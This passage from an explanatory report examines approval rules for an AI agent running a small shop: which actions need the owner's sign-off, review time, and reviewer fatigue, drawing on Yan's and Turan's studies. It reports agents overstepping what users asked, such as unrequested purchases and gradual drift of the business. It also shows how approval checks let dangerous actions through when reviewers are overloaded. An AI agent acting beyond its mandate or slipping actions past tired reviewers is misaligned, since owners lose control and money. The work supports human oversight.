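|---|---|---|
| Sell a rival a perpetual, exclusive licence of the customer list for $20,000 | Yes | Clause 2 covers it, although the shop still owns the list |
| Sign a two-year supplier contract at $3,500 a month, with no early exit | Yes | Clause 5 counts the whole $84,000 |
| Offer 60% off everything for a weekend | No | The agent forecasts that a fifth of the stock will sell, but all of it does |
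| Switch to its maker's paid email service for $90 a month | Yes | Clause 10 has no minimum amount |
| Place two $28,000 orders with one supplier in a week | Yes | Clause 5 adds them together |
| Sell one company $50,000 of gift cards for $40,000 | Yes | Clause 4 covers it, because the shop owes goods later |
| Give a second agent $2,000 a month for advertising | Yes | Clause 10 |
| Delete five years of order records to save $40 a month | No | It is cheap, and no clause mentions records |
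| Pay a regular $11,000 invoice into the supplier's "new" bank account | No | It is below the limits, but the message came from a fraudster |
| Close the shop's website and sell only through a large marketplace, which charges nothing to join | Yes | The catch-all applies, because the marketplace would hold the customers' details |

Seven of the ten need approval. The supplier contract shows why the wording matters, because a $5,000 limit on each payment would have let all 24 payments through.

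The discount is the most expensive gap. The stock cost $480,000 and brings in $320,000, so the shop loses $160,000 and has nothing left to sell. A limit on spending doesn't prevent this, because the shop's bank balance goes up. A rule worded by effect doesn't either, because the effect depends on how many customers respond, and the agent guessed wrong. The owner adds a rule that when the agent offers stock below cost, the loss on the whole quantity offered counts as money spent. The agent would then be committing $160,000 in a week, well above the $90,000 limit. It could still discount a few spades without asking.

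A daily backup that the agent can't reach is a better way to deal with the deletion. It costs little and saves the owner from reading requests about old files. For the invoice, she adds a clause that any payment above $1,000 to a new bank account must wait until she confirms it by calling a number the shop already had.

Clause 4 also covers too much, because selling a customer a $25 gift card brings in money now and creates an obligation later. She exempts cards sold at full price, up to $40,000 outstanding at any time (1% of yearly sales). The discounted $50,000 deal still needs her approval.

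Protecting the customer list requires another change. Clause 2 wouldn't cover an offer from the rival to pay for a one-year, non-exclusive copy, yet the rival could keep using the names after the year ended. The revised clause covers letting anyone outside the shop copy the list for their own use. Her approval still wouldn't remove the customers' privacy rights, which she can't waive.

The list will still miss some changes. The agent could replace good tools with cheap gadgets a few at a time, and after two years the owner would have a different shop. Signal gradually changed from an oil company into a conglomerate in a similar way. A clause strict enough to prevent this would require the owner to approve every new product, so she looks for it at the quarterly review instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a related problem, in which agents stayed within their permissions but did more than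 their users had asked. The agent therefore needs a clear description of its job as well as a list of reserved decisions.

### How long the reviews take

Yan's study gives a starting point for estimating the burden of approving every action. In the study, 113 people without a software background oversaw a simulated personal assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. They took 142.1 seconds on average, or about eight seconds an action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

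At that speed, approving 2,000 actions takes the owner about 4 hours 23 minutes a day, or nearly 31 hours a week. If she spent two minutes on each, she would need almost 67 hours a day.

The estimate for the repaired list covers four weeks. The frequencies and times are guesses for this invented shop.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and discounts above a size limit | 3 | 20 | 60 |
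| Decisions about the agent or its maker | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Payments to new bank accounts | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Doubtful cases under the catch-all | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Decisions reserved by kind | One every 24 weeks | 180 | 30 |
| Weekly report and a random sample of actions | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | | | 300 |

That is five hours in four weeks, or 75 minutes a week. She decides on about 17 requests while the agent takes 56,000 actions. If requests of every kind tripled, she would need 2 hours 45 minutes a week, still less than a tenth of the time it would take to click through everything. The weekly sample takes the most time, but it is her main chance to notice mistakes that the list doesn't cover. She can occasionally plant a flawed request to test herself.

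### What happens if the threshold is too low

Lowering the $30,000 limit would produce more requests for review but could reduce protection, as Turan's simulation shows. The simulation assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose the owner's capacity is 25 reviews and she starts fresh each morning. One day the agent asks to spend $60,000 on the wrong goods, and this request arrives at a random point among that day's requests.

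| What needs approval | Requests a day | Chance that she stops the $60,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments above $30,000 | Fewer than 1 | 100% |
| Payments above $1,000 | About 3 | 100% |
| Every payment | About 250 | 34% |
| Every action | About 2,000 | 22% |

All four rules send her the $60,000 order. Under the last two, she will probably approve it, because she has already approved dozens of postage labels. In Turan's simulation with the same capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the system referred only 64% of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the direction of the result is more believable than the percentages.

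Checking every order above the table's $1,000 limit takes time. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and her time is worth $60 an hour, each check costs $20. If a bad order loses half its value, checking a $30,000 order is worthwhile when more than one in 750 is bad, while checking a $2,000 order is worthwhile only when more than one in 50 is. With a new agent that gets one order in 100 wrong, she should check everything above $4,000. She might start with that limit and raise it to $30,000 as the agent's record improves.

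But asking less often may not be enough to make her careful. In another of Yan's groups, people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 requests, compared with 18 in the group asked to approve every action. Yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in that group. The two groups didn't see quite the same requests, and no real money was at stake, but the result is still evidence against the idea that people read carefully as long as they have little to read.

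Yan explains that "ask" postpones a decision the user could have made in advance. The shop's owner can make more of these decisions in advance. If she would never want the agent to borrow, clause 4 should forbid it, and she can go to the bank herself when the shop needs a loan. The same applies to selling or closing the business. She can keep the passwords for the web address and the company's legal filings, so the agent can't do either and never needs to ask.
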